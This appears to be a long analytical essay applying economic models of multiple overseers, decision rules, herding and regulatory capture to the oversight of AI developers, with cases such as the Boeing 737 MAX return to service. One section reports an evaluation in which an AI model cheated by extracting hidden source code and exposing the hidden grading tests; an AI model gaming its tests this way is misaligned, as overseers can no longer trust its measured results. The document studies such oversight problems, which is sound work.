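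This happens because regulators have to leave the firm some profit in return for honest information about its costs. Regulators who pay the firm separately act as if that profit cost them twice as much, much like Gailmard's committees when each makes its own deduction. Monitoring discourages self-dealing, which makes it easier for the firm to cut costs and so reduces the profit regulators have to leave it. Each regulator therefore sees an extra benefit in monitoring, and in this example that benefit outweighs the temptation to free-ride. But both also set easier cost targets, so the firm works less hard to cut its costs.

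Full coordination is still the best arrangement for the regulators. Separate monitoring may bring self-dealing below 0.10, but with these numbers it costs more than nine times as much as coordinated monitoring, and effort to reduce costs falls by at least 0.25. The analogous risk for AI developers is that uncoordinated overseers demand more inspections and accept weaker results.

The comparison with a single regulator also depends heavily on the example, in which overall monitoring is the product of the regulators' efforts. One regulator alone therefore achieves no monitoring, however hard it works. For the same reason, there is always another equilibrium in which neither regulator monitors because each expects the other not to.

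Suppose in the audit example that one body can inspect a developer's model, another can compel it to hand over internal records, and only the two together can prove a breach. If both investigate and each succeeds with probability 0.6, they prove the breach 36 per cent of the time. That is worth 3.6 to each overseer, more than the cost of 3, so each investigates if it expects the other to. Neither can free-ride, because neither gains anything from the other's work alone. But if each expects the other to do nothing, neither investigates. They need reassurance about each other's plans, which is easier to provide than a binding division of costs.

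*Monitoring a Common Agent* (Khalil, Martimort and Parigi, 2005) studies two financiers who fund a project run by an agent. Only the agent observes the profit, but the financiers can demand payments or monitor the agent to recover some of it. Their monitoring efforts overlap, as Gailmard's audits do, so two efforts of 0.6 together recover 84 per cent of the profit. Here too, financiers monitor more when they share a monitor but set payments separately than when they merge. But monitoring separately reduces the total amount of monitoring, contrary to Caro Burnett and Carrasco's result.

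The difference comes from how one financier's monitoring affects the other's. Let θ be the agent's profit, and let *H* measure how much more the financiers can extract from more profitable agents by monitoring this one more closely. Let *s* be the increase in the other financier's monitoring when the first raises its own by one unit. Apart from an adjustment for overlap, which is the same in every case, a financier's benefit from extra monitoring is

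*H*(1 + *s*) − (θ/2)(1 − *s*)

For merged financiers, the benefit is *H*. Suppose profits are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and this agent's profit is 1.5, so *H* = 0.5. With a shared monitor, *s* is 1 and the benefit is 1, double the merged financiers' 0.5. When the financiers monitor separately, *s* is less than 1. If it is 0.5, the benefit is 0.375, so they monitor less than merged financiers would. As *s* approaches zero, the benefit becomes negative, and they don't monitor this agent at all.

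The value of *s* depends on what each financier expects of the other, and the model has a continuum of equilibria. In every equilibrium, separate financiers monitor less than those with a shared monitor, and they stop monitoring above some level of profit. In some equilibria, they monitor less than merged financiers at every profit level except the very highest, where neither monitors.

Caro Burnett and Carrasco say their result differs because their regulators' efforts reinforce each other rather than overlap, and because their regulators can set cost targets as well as monitor. The first reason is not enough on its own. Khalil and colleagues note that reinforcing efforts would worsen free-riding in their model, where the agent chooses from the combinations of payment and monitoring that each financier offers. Closer monitoring by one financier would make additional monitoring by the other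 more burdensome to the agent, so the agent would choose less of it. The cost targets therefore seem essential to the explanation.

In both models, overseers commit to a level of monitoring in a contract and transfer money to or from the agent. Regulators of AI developers mostly decide whether to open an investigation and pay for it themselves, which is closer to Gailmard's audit decision. Khalil and colleagues treat less monitoring as better for society because the financiers' monitoring only redistributes money and doesn't change the profit. Regulators' checks do more than that, since a missed safety failure can harm people other than the developer and its regulators.

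### Evidence from agencies with many committees

The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 urged Congress to create a single main oversight committee for homeland security in each chamber. Instead, the Department of Homeland Security came to answer to 108 committees and subcommittees. Clinton, Lewis and Selin (2014), in *Influencing the Bureaucracy*, used a survey to test whether more committees give Congress more influence over an agency.

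The survey went to 6,690 federal executives during the Congress of 2007–2009, when Democrats controlled both chambers and a Republican was president. At least partial answers came from 2,225 of them (33 per cent), covering 128 agencies and bureaus. The executives rated how much influence the White House and congressional committees had over policy in their agency. They also estimated how many committees actively oversaw it, choosing from bands of none, 1–2, 3–4 and so on up to nine or more. Subtracting the rating for congressional committees from the rating for the White House gave a score from −4 to +4.

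Agencies with more committees reported relatively less congressional influence. Across 95 agencies, moving up one band in the number of committees shifted the score towards the White House by 0.22 points (standard error 0.11), nearly a third of a standard deviation. This estimate controls for the agency's number of policy areas, ideology, importance to the president's agenda and other characteristics. Among executives within the same agency, the shift was smaller, at 0.07 points, or about a tenth of a standard deviation. Going from no active committees to nine or more moved the score by roughly half a standard deviation.

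The causation could run the other way, if the president's attempts to control an agency draw in more committees. But Clinton and colleagues found that agencies whose executives reported growing White House involvement or more political appointees did not have more active committees. Agencies central to the president's agenda did, but the main estimates already account for that. The House and Senate also set committee jurisdictions in advance, and there was no evidence that they had redrawn them in response to presidential influence.

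Clinton and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of the number of committees from the effect of disagreement among them. For 30 agencies, they identified the committees that executives named (11 on average, ranging from 3 to 21) and estimated each committee's political position from its members' votes. The number of committees still predicted greater White House influence, while the spread of their positions had no detectable effect. This fits Gailmard's argument that having several overseers can weaken control even when their aims don't conflict. However, Clinton and colleagues call the test speculative. At 25 of the 30 agencies, committees fell on both sides of the agency's own position, so there were few cases where many committees agreed to compare with those where many disagreed.

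Free-riding is only one possible explanation. Another is that Congress usually has to agree on a collective response to the president, and each additional committee means more negotiation. AI overseers that can act alone don't face that obstacle. The survey also measured perceived influence relative to a powerful rival, not how much checking anyone did. An agency with nine committees might face more inquiries than an agency with two and still give the committees less attention.

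## Separate technical assessments and how to combine them

In Gailmard's model, an audit either uncovers the truth or finds nothing. A technical assessment (an overseer's own test or analysis of a model or its safeguards) can also be wrong. An assessor may clear a developer that skipped some of its promised tests, or accuse one that ran them all. A second assessor can correct these errors if it doesn't repeat them, but someone has to decide what happens when the two disagree.

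Combining separate assessments into one outcome requires a decision rule. Overseers might act if any one of them finds a breach, if a majority do, or only if all do. One overseer might also defer to another.

### What a second assessment adds

Suppose each of two assessors misses 30 per cent of breaches and raises a false alarm in 10 per cent of sound cases. If their errors are independent, overseers who act when either assessor reports a breach miss only 0.3² = 9 per cent of breaches, but they also act wrongly in 1 − 0.9² = 19 per cent of sound cases. Overseers who act only when both assessors report a breach act wrongly in just 0.1² = 1 per cent of sound cases, but they miss 1 − 0.7² = 51 per cent of breaches.

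Assessors often make the same mistakes because they share data, methods or assumptions. If each errs with probability *e* and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, then

P(both err) = *e*² + *ρe*(1 − *e*)

It is as if the two assessors acted as one with probability *ρ* and worked independently otherwise. With *ρ* = 0.5, both miss the same breach 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21 = 19.5 per cent of the time.

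| Decision rule | Independent errors: missed breaches, false alarms | Correlation of 0.5: missed breaches, false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One assessor, or one defers to the other | 30%, 10% | 30%, 10% |
| Act on either finding | 9%, 19% | 19.5%, 14.5% |
| Require both findings | 51%, 1% | 40.5%, 5.5% |
| Majority of three | 21.6%, 2.8% | 25.8%, 6.4% |

At a correlation of 1, every rule gives 30 and 10 per cent, and the extra assessments only repeat the first.

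A lone assessor's error rates lie exactly halfway between those of the two rules for pairs. So unless errors under the two rules do equal harm overall, adding a second assessor helps under one rule and makes things worse under the other. A majority of three, however, reduces both kinds of error.

The correlation of 0.5 is only an illustration, but AI assessors could make the same errors for several reasons. They may test a model with the same access, read the same documents from the developer and run the same public benchmarks. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports many questions about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence. Assessors with few proven methods to choose from are likely to choose the same ones.

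### Choosing between the rules

Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compare two kinds of organisation that accept or reject projects. In a polyarchy, either of two firms can accept a project alone. In a hierarchy, two bureaus must approve a project in turn. Both organisations accept a project that both screeners like and reject one that both dislike, so they differ only when the screeners disagree. The choice between them therefore depends on whether the projects they disagree about are worth accepting on average.

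The same reasoning applies to breaches. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 cases are breaches. If the assessors' errors are independent, they disagree about 84 of the breaches (42 per cent) and 144 of the sound cases (18 per cent). Acting when only one assessor finds a breach catches those 84 breaches but also raises 144 false alarms. This is the better rule if missing a breach does more than 1.7 times as much harm as a false alarm.

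Suppose a missed breach counts as a loss of 5 and a false alarm as a loss of 1. With one assessor, the total loss is 380 per 1,000 cases. With two, acting when either reports a breach reduces the loss to 242, while acting only when both do raises it to 518. A third assessor then adds little, because acting on the majority finding gives a loss of 238.

Correlation between the assessors' errors doesn't change which rule is best if it is the same for misses and false alarms. A correlation of 0.5 halves the number of disagreements among both breaches and sound cases, so a disagreement is as strong a sign of a breach as before. But the second assessor then reduces the loss by only 69, instead of 138. In general, a correlation of *ρ* multiplies the second assessor's value by 1 − *ρ*. A less accurate assessor may therefore be the better choice if it uses a different method from the first. One that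 misses 40 per cent of breaches, with independent errors, reduces the loss to 272, while one that misses 30 per cent, with a correlation of 0.5, reduces it only to 311.

The effect of requiring all overseers to agree depends on what they are deciding. When the rule covers the release of a model, any one overseer can block the developer, whereas a unanimity rule for penalties lets any one of them protect it. Sah and Stiglitz prove more generally that, apart from coordination costs, a polyarchy that needs one acceptance is equivalent to a hierarchy in which it takes two vetoes to stop a project.

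A developer that needs only one favourable assessment may also try one assessor after another until it gets one. In the example, a developer in breach has a 30 per cent chance of being cleared by each assessor and a 66 per cent chance of being cleared by at least one of three. Sah and Stiglitz consider letting firms label the projects they reject, so that the next firm can apply a stricter standard to them. A public record of failed assessments would let later assessors do the same with AI models.

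Larger groups have more rules to choose from, because they can require any number of votes from one to all. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, derive the best level of consensus for a committee from the relative costs of the two errors and the cost of further evaluation. That level need not be a simple majority.

### Voting when all must agree

So far we have assumed that assessors report what they find. If their reports count as votes, they may have reason to report something else, as Feddersen and Pesendorfer showed for juries in 1998. Dewan's *When Consensus Acquits* summarizes their result as showing that requiring unanimity to convict is a bad rule that convicts the innocent.

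Under unanimity, a juror's vote matters only if everyone else votes to convict. The argument is that if all the others were convinced, it would usually mean the defendant is guilty, so a juror who reasons this way votes to convict despite having doubts.

Two assessors who must agree on a penalty face the same problem. Suppose one has found nothing. Its vote matters only if the other votes for a penalty. If the other votes honestly, the case is one of the mixed cases above, about 37 per cent of which are breaches. If a missed breach is five times as harmful as a false alarm, a penalty is justified whenever the probability of a breach is above 17 per cent, so the assessor votes for a penalty despite finding nothing.

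The other assessor can reason the same way, which makes its vote less informative. If both behave alike, then in equilibrium each votes for a penalty after about a quarter of its clean results. Together they penalise 10 per cent of sound cases rather than 1 per cent, and miss 40 per cent of breaches rather than 51 per cent. They make as many false accusations as a single assessor would and still miss more breaches. In another equilibrium, one assessor always votes for a penalty and leaves the decision to the other, which makes the second assessment useless.

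People do vote this way in the laboratory. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) tested groups of three or six, under a majority or unanimity rule, with or without discussion before the vote. Under unanimity, many subjects voted for the equivalent of conviction when their own information pointed to innocence. The theory explained individual votes well but group decisions less well.

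Unlike jurors in the basic jury model, overseers can also talk to each other and order more tests if they disagree. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds communication and mistrials to the model and finds conditions under which jurors vote honestly and unanimity leads to fewer errors than any other voting rule.

The example shows why mistrials matter so much. Suppose the two assessors must agree before a case is decided either way, and run fresh tests whenever they disagree. If each round's errors are independent of the last, they eventually miss 15.5 per cent of breaches and penalise 1.2 per cent of sound cases. The loss per 1,000 cases falls to 165, well below that of any rule in the table, and each case takes about 2.6 assessments on average. Repeating a flawed test would not bring this benefit, because the assessor would probably make the same mistake again. Retesting also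 takes time, so overseers would have to decide whether the model stays on the market in the meantime.

### Agreement after seeing each other's findings

Assessors can lose their independence by reading each other's conclusions too early. In the example, an assessor finds a breach in 70 per cent of cases that have one and 10 per cent of cases that don't, so finding a breach multiplies the odds that there is one by seven, and finding none divides them by three. Suppose half of all cases have a breach, and each assessor reports whichever conclusion it considers more likely.

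If two assessors work blind and both report a breach, the odds of a breach are 49 to 1, a probability of 98 per cent. If the second assessor instead sees the first one's report of a breach before making its own, the odds still favour a breach by 7/3 to 1 even when its own test finds nothing, so it reports a breach whatever its test finds. Its report therefore adds no evidence, and the odds stay at 7 to 1, a probability of 87.5 per cent. Any later assessor who saw these reports would have the same reason to agree, a pattern economists call herding.

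In this example, agreement that there was no breach can be taken at face value, because two clean reports mean that two tests found nothing. If the first assessor clears the developer and the second finds a breach, the odds of a breach are again 7/3 to 1, so the second reports it. If breaches were rarer, assessors could herd towards clearance. When reading a consensus, it helps to ask what the later assessors would have reported if their own results had been different.

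Assessors may also herd to protect their reputations. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) mentions a model by Ottaviani and Sorensen in which experts have the same preferences but different abilities. The experts want to look able, so the order in which they speak can affect what they say.

Herding makes extra agreement uninformative, but not evidence for the opposite view. Dewan describes a more severe failure, in which something makes everyone agree whatever the truth is. In the Sanhedrin, the court that tried capital cases under Talmudic law, a defendant went free if all the judges voted to convict. Dewan explains this rule with a model in which the judges usually vote independently, but an outside power or a dominant member sometimes fixes the verdict. In this model, a dissenting vote proves that the verdict wasn't fixed.

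Suppose five assessors are each right 80 per cent of the time. If they are independent, a four-to-one result in favour of a breach is 64 times as likely when there was a breach as when there wasn't, and a unanimous result is 1,024 times as likely. But if there is also a 2 per cent chance that some common cause makes all five report a breach regardless of the facts, the unanimous result is only 17 times as likely after a real breach, so it is weaker evidence than the four-to-one result. At a chance of about half a per cent, the two results are equally strong evidence. The same calculation applies to five favourable reports on a model, where the common cause might be a faulty benchmark that every model passes.

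The Sanhedrin had its most junior judges vote first so that they couldn't defer to their seniors. AI overseers could likewise protect their independence by recording their findings before they see anyone else's. Exchanging data afterwards does no harm, because the problem is assessors replacing their own results with someone else's conclusion. If the second assessor in the herding example had published its clean test result along with its opinion, readers could have combined the two assessors' results correctly.

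### Assigning assessors to opposite sides

Overseers can also divide the work by asking one assessor to argue for a conclusion and another to argue against it. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, give an economic reason for this. Beniers and colleagues restate their model, in which a decision maker can keep the status quo or change it in either of two opposite directions. Evidence may exist on each side, but the decision maker cannot verify the effort investigators put into finding it, and so can reward them only according to the final decision.

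A single investigator has little reason to look for evidence on both sides of a question. If it finds evidence for both, the two cancel out and the decision maker keeps the status quo, as if the investigator had found nothing. An investigator that already has evidence for one side would therefore rather not find any for the other.

Suppose an overseer can tighten a developer's testing duties, relax them or leave them alone. Searching for evidence on either side costs 1 and succeeds with probability 0.4. Even if a single investigator has to plan both searches in advance, the overseer must promise at least 12.5, paid if the duties change in either direction, to make both worthwhile. The investigator's expected pay is then 6, for work that costs 2. With two advocates, each needs a reward of only about 4.2 if the decision goes its way, which happens 24 per cent of the time. Each advocate's expected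 pay is therefore 1, the cost of its search. If searches succeeded half the time or more, no reward based on the decision would persuade a single investigator to do both.

An AI developer already has a strong incentive to gather evidence that its model is safe enough to release. By this logic, an overseer should focus on finding evidence that the model is dangerous. However, Beniers and colleagues assume that investigators can neither forge nor conceal evidence, and a developer can withhold an unfavourable test result. They cite a model by Milgrom and Roberts in which interested parties can conceal what they know. In that model, conflict between the parties makes a naive decision maker more likely to get the information, because one party gains from revealing what the other would hide.

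When both advocates search at the same time and one finds evidence early, the other may give up because its side can no longer win. To keep the second advocate working, the decision maker has to pay it for preserving the status quo, which sometimes means paying it for doing nothing. Beniers and colleagues show that it is cheaper to have one advocate search after the other, though this takes longer or turns up less information. For example, a developer could submit its case for release before a challenger starts work.

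Advocates are useful for the evidence they find, but their conclusions shouldn't count as votes, since one of them would object whatever the evidence showed. The advocates therefore investigate separately, and a single decision maker weighs the results.

### Redundancy when assessors react to each other

Martin Landau made the classic case for duplication in public administration in 1969. Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) quotes his warning that an organisation with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect error. By contrast, if three independent assessors each miss 30 per cent of breaches, all three will miss a given breach only 2.7 per cent of the time.

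This works for machine parts, which don't become less reliable when an engineer installs a backup, but overseers can become less reliable when another is added. If two assessors with independent errors relied on each other so much that each one's miss rate rose from 30 to 55 per cent, overseers who acted when either one reported a breach would miss 30 per cent of breaches, as many as with one careful assessor. If the assessors' errors had a correlation of 0.5, a rise to 42 per cent would be enough to cancel the benefit of the second assessor.

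In *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, Ting (2003) objects that earlier work took the behaviour of agencies as given. In Ting's model, a political principal chooses how many agents to assign to a task, and the agents choose their policies or their effort. Redundancy can help if the agents' preferences differ from the principal's. It helps less if even one agent wants roughly what the principal wants, and several agents may then be less effective than one because they fail to coordinate. The principal may also not need redundancy if it can take the task away from an agent.

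Landau's argument therefore holds best where a legislature has reason to distrust its first overseer. If that overseer is competent and shares the legislature's aims, a second one is less valuable and may do harm. A second assessment by someone with different methods may still be worthwhile, but its benefit depends on both assessors continuing to work hard.

Assessors may also change their standards deliberately. Sah and Stiglitz show that when a project needs two approvals, each bureau sets a lower standard than a firm that can approve a project alone, because it knows the other bureau will also check. An assessor who shares the power to block a model has a similar reason to be lenient. These choices can reverse which rule is better. With fixed error rates, a larger share of bad projects favours requiring both approvals. But in an example where screeners choose their own standards and gains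 and losses are equal, requiring only one approval is better when most projects are bad, because screeners set higher standards and a good project rejected by one can still be approved by the other. Error rates measured under one decision rule are therefore an unreliable guide to how another rule would perform.

### The return of the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators stopped relying on each other's assessments after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) grounded the aircraft on 12 March 2019, although the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had primary responsibility for Boeing's designs. AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021) reports that EASA's director, Patrick Ky, told a committee of the European Parliament that a safety agreement in force since 2011 had progressively reduced European involvement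 in projects approved by the FAA. European approval of a US aircraft therefore added less and less evidence to the American approval.

About 20 EASA experts worked for about 20 months on the agency's own assessment for the 737 MAX's return to service, according to EASA (2020). Ky said that the agency carried out its own flight tests and simulator sessions rather than relying on others. AirlineRatings' *European safety agency gives green light to 737 MAX* lists the conditions that EASA had set soon after the grounding, including a sufficient understanding of both accidents, EASA's approval of Boeing's design changes and an independent review of the design by EASA itself.

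EASA finally required new software, rewiring and other physical changes, pilot training, revised manuals and procedures, and a test flight without passengers before each aircraft returned to commercial service. EASA's separate review didn't produce all of these changes, since Boeing had also modified the aircraft to satisfy the FAA. The clearest sign of the review's influence is that Boeing agreed, at EASA's insistence, to improve the aircraft again in the medium term.

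The FAA published its final approval on 20 November 2020. EASA published its proposed conditions four days later, allowed 28 days for comments and, according to Reuters' *Boeing 737 MAX safe to return to service in Europe, regulator says* (2021), lifted its ban on 27 January 2021. The aircraft returned to Europe 68 days after the FAA's approval, about a tenth of the time it spent grounded there. The gap was short because EASA did most of its review while the FAA was doing its own, which delayed Boeing much less than two reviews in sequence would have.

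Canada and Brazil had also cleared the aircraft before Europe did, as Business Traveler USA's *Regulators Clear 737 Max for Return to Europe's Skies* (2021) reports. Each authority could ground the aircraft only in its own airspace, so a false alarm by one authority would affect only that market.

Harm from a missed danger is harder to limit in this way for AI. An airliner mostly endangers its passengers and the people beneath it, so a regulator that grounds it protects the people in its own territory. A model on sale only in the United States can still help someone attack a computer in Germany. If the European Commission blocked a dangerous model that American authorities had cleared, Europeans would lose access to it but still face part of the risk.

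The case also can't show how many faults EASA would have missed if it had accepted the FAA's conclusions. Both agencies examined the same manufacturer's redesign, so their errors may have been correlated even though their tests were separate.

### Same data, different scores

Assessors can also reach very different results from the same data. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR (2026) found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same software set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, it added code to its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests METR would use to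 grade it.

| How METR scored cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three use the same attempts at the same tasks. METR doesn't regard any of them as a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

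Suppose a safety commitment required extra security for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours. An overseer that counted cheating as failure would find that the duty didn't apply, while one that discarded attempts involving cheating would find that it did. They would disagree about the standard without either making a factual mistake, so the error formula doesn't cover their disagreement. Enforcing the duty if either overseer found that it applied would mean using the scoring method that gives the higher time horizon, and averaging the two results would not produce a meaningful measure.

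The right score also depends on what the overseer wants to know. An overseer who wants to know whether a model can complete a long engineering task honestly can reasonably count cheating as failure, but one worried about a model breaking out of its restrictions should treat the same cheating as a demonstration of skill. Overseers can avoid some of these disputes by agreeing on a scoring method before they see the results, or by publishing the result under each method, as METR did.

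A second overseer that only rescored METR's data would learn how much the conclusion depends on scoring, but nothing new about the model. It might learn something new about the model by running its own tests. METR thinks that the prompts in its set-up and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so another assessor with different prompts could see different behaviour.

METR had no robust measurement of its own, so it relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. It concluded from these that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. That inference is reasonable, but it depends partly on the developer's own measurements. If those scores were wrong, METR and OpenAI would probably both be wrong, and so would any other assessor that relied on them.

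## Regulatory capture with one overseer and with several

The overseers described so far wanted to catch a developer that breaks its commitments, even when they checked too little or judged badly. An overseer may instead come to serve the developer's interests, which is called regulatory capture. Several overseers can be much harder to capture than one, or no harder at all, depending on what each can do alone and whom they rely on.

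### Bought and dependent overseers

George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture in a 1971 article, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase there. Stigler argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". In his account, firms lobby officials, help finance their campaigns and give them jobs after they leave office. ProMarket (2021) explains that the industry usually wins because a small group of producers can organise more easily than a large number of consumers.

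Frontier AI has few producers and a very large public, so Stigler's argument seems to fit it well. But another ProMarket article praises his work while listing five core weaknesses in it, starting with his most famous sentence, which it says is overstated. Regulators do sometimes act against a powerful industry, as California did when it sued OpenAI.

In 1986, the economist Jean Tirole studied capture as a principal-agent problem with three levels. A government relies on a regulator for information about a firm, and the regulator can hide what it finds in return for a favour. To prevent this, the government has to make honest reporting worth more to the regulator than anything the firm would give it to stay silent.

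Softer forms of capture don't require a deal. *A theory of soft capture* (Agrell and Gautier, 2010) models a regulator that must inform a political principal about something only the firm can observe directly. An overseer in that position may just repeat what the firm tells it. METR's use of OpenAI's benchmark scores for GPT-5.6 Sol shows how this dependence can arise, although METR disclosed that the scores came from OpenAI.

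Overseers can also depend on a developer for access, money or future jobs. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that the large AI companies can limit outside evaluators' access and do without their evaluations. An evaluator that wants to test a company's next model therefore has a reason to go easy on the current one. A standards body that developers fund has a similar reason, as does an official who hopes to work for a developer, even without a job offer.

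### The price of silence

Suppose a developer gains 5 from hiding a breach and must give up 3 in favours or concessions to win over each overseer. The number of overseers it has to win over depends on what each can do alone.

| Arrangement | Cheapest way to hide the breach | Does the developer hide it? |
|---|---|---|
| One overseer | 3 | Yes |
| Two overseers, either of which can expose the breach | 6 | No |
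| Two overseers, either of which can clear the developer | 3 | Yes |
| Two overseers, either of which can expose the breach, with one patron | 4 | Yes |

In the second row, a second overseer protects the public because the developer has to silence both. In the third row, the developer needs only one favourable verdict, so it can ignore the other overseer. In the last row, both overseers depend on the same patron, such as a minister who controls their budgets, so the developer silences both by winning over the patron for 4.

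A majority vote among three overseers also costs 6 to capture, because the developer needs two of them. But adding overseers is less useful when the developer has a lot to gain. If hiding the breach were worth 50, the government would need 17 overseers at a price of 3 each. Releasing a frontier model can be worth a great deal to a developer, so the price of each overseer may matter more than the number of overseers.

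Softer forms of capture may require almost nothing from the developer. If a developer threatens to withdraw an evaluator's access and the evaluator gives in, the developer loses nothing. Silencing two evaluators, or even ten, is then as easy as silencing one if they all fear losing access.

Dependence may also make overseers lenient by chance, without the developer targeting any particular one. As with errors in technical assessments, a second overseer is then less useful if the two tend to become lenient together, and useless if a shared patron always sways both or neither.

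### Why divided knowledge makes side deals less attractive

Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, show that a government can protect itself against capture by splitting regulatory tasks and sources of information among several regulators, none of which has to be incorruptible. Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet (2010), in *The Public Management of Risk*, describe this arrangement as "Chinese walls" between regulators. Each regulator lacks information that the other has, which makes it harder for either to strike an efficient deal with the firm.

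For example, suppose a developer would pay one overseer up to 5 to stay silent about a breach if the other overseer has found nothing. If the other has found a related fault that will bring most of the penalty anyway, the developer would pay only up to 2. An overseer that knew both findings could ask for the full amount each time. An overseer that knows only its own finding can ask for at most 2 if it wants the developer to accept in either case. A reward slightly above 2 for reporting the breach is then enough to keep that overseer honest.

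Laffont and Martimort's result holds for safe offers like these, which the firm accepts whatever its circumstances. An overseer could instead ask for 5 and risk a refusal. If the two cases are equally likely, the overseer would get 2.5 on average, so it would prefer that risk, and the reward of just over 2 would no longer be enough.

Laffont (2000), in *Multiregulation and Development*, includes a simpler model of the same type, written with Mathieu Meleu. In the original, a firm hides the fact that its costs are low so that the government will pay it more. Applied to a developer that has broken a commitment, the model has four steps:

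1. The government sets a reward for each overseer, which depends on what both of them report.
2. Each overseer finds either proof of the breach or nothing. It can hide proof but cannot invent it.
3. An overseer with proof offers to hide it in return for everything the developer would gain. It decides this before it knows what the other overseer has found.
4. The developer refuses if the other overseer has reported the breach, because silence no longer has any value. Otherwise it accepts.

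Suppose again that hiding the breach is worth 5 to the developer. Favours are risky and awkward to deliver, so a favour on which the developer spends 5 is worth only 4 to the overseer. Each source of information reveals a breach with probability 0.6, independently of the other.

A single overseer with both sources finds proof of 84 per cent of breaches. It could stay silent about each of these in return for a favour worth 4, so the government has to reward each report with at least 4. This minimum reward averages 0.84 × 4 = 3.36 per breach.

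If two overseers have one source each, an overseer with proof knows there is a 60 per cent chance that the other has proof too. If the other reports it, the developer won't pay for silence. The expected value of a side deal is therefore 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, and a reward of 1.6 per report is enough to prevent it. Rewarding both overseers costs an average of 2 × 0.6 × 1.6 = 1.92 per breach.

In general, let *G* be the developer's gain from hiding the breach and *k* the share of a favour's value that reaches the overseer. Let *B* be the chance that both sources reveal the breach and *E* the chance that exactly one does. The average cost of keeping overseers honest is

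*kG*(*B* + *E*) with one overseer

*kGE* with two

Division saves *kGB*, because an overseer cannot sell its silence when the other also has proof and reports it.

With a flat reward of 1.6, both overseers may sell their silence, because each one's silence is worth more if it expects the other to sell. Laffont and Meleu solve this by paying nothing when both overseers report and 4 when only one does. The average cost is still 1.92, but an overseer that expects the other to stay silent can now earn as much by reporting as the most the developer could pay it. AI evaluators don't receive such bounties, though the public credit for being the only one to expose a breach may have a similar effect.

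### Overlapping evidence

The saving depends on how often the two overseers find the same breaches. In the following figures, the overall chance of finding proof stays at 84 per cent.

| Overlap between the overseers' evidence | Chance that both find proof | Chance that only one does | Cost of keeping two overseers honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.84 | 3.36 |
| Independent | 0.36 | 0.48 | 1.92 |
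| Complete | 0.84 | 0 | 0 |

If two overseers' evidence never overlaps, an overseer with proof knows that nobody else has it, so keeping two overseers honest costs as much as keeping one honest. If their evidence overlaps completely, each knows that the other has the same proof, and neither can profit from staying silent if it expects the other to report.

When overseers are honest, overlap between them is a disadvantage because they miss the same breaches. A legislature should therefore want overseers with different methods if it worries mainly about poor tests, and overseers who look at some of the same evidence if it worries mainly about capture.

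Besides requiring rewards for overseers, the threat of capture reduces useful production. In Laffont and Meleu's model, the government orders less from firms that report high costs, because this reduces what a low-cost firm can gain by posing as one of them. The equivalent in AI might be a rigid rule that leaves overseers little to decide and therefore little to sell, but also stops them from adapting tests to a new model. In Laffont and Meleu's model, two regulators are cheaper to keep honest than one, so the government doesn't have to cut its orders as much.

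Laffont stresses that this benefit depends on the government adjusting the overseers' rewards to exploit their lack of coordination. A legislature that created a second AI agency but ignored its staff's incentives might get much less from the division than the model predicts.

### Overseers that collude with each other

The calculation changes if the two overseers can compare findings before either approaches the developer. When both have proof, they can agree to stay silent in exchange for a favour worth 4 and split it. The government then has to pay each of them 2 to report. When only one has proof, the government has to pay that overseer 4. The average cost is 0.36 × 4 + 0.48 × 4 = 3.36, the same as with a single overseer.

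Laffont doesn't expect collusion between regulators to be perfect, because each knows things the other doesn't, which makes deals between them harder to arrange. A government can make these deals harder still by controlling what information each regulator receives. But regulators in similar positions can easily exchange favours, and he warns particularly about bodies that supervise each other. For example, two AI evaluators that review each other's reports might both learn to be lenient.

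Sharing information can help overseers both detect breaches and hide them. The effect depends largely on timing. If each overseer records its findings where others can read them before the overseers confer, it can no longer take a bribe to hide them. This also prevents assessors from copying each other's conclusions.

Dividing oversight may be hardest where it is most useful. Where favours pass easily from firms to officials, capture is a bigger threat and division can save more, but officials may also find it easier to collude. Suppose 40 per cent of a favour's value reaches an overseer and the overseers have a 10 per cent chance of colluding. Division then saves an average of 0.65 per breach in the example. If 80 per cent reaches the overseer but the chance of collusion is 60 per cent, the average saving falls to 0.58. Laffont and Meleu similarly find that separate regulators are more valuable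 in developing countries but also more costly to keep separate.

### Separate checks before and after an accident

Overseers can also divide their work by time. Hiriart and colleagues study a firm whose carelessness may cause an accident. A monitor can inspect the firm before an accident or investigate after one, and either way may learn whether the firm took proper care. The firm would like to pay the monitor to hide its carelessness.

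If one agency does both jobs, the firm can spread its favours over more occasions. This helps the firm because large favours are disproportionately hard to deliver in secret. For example, if delivering a favour of size *b* costs *b*²/10, one favour of 4 costs 1.6, while two favours of 2 cost 0.8 in total.

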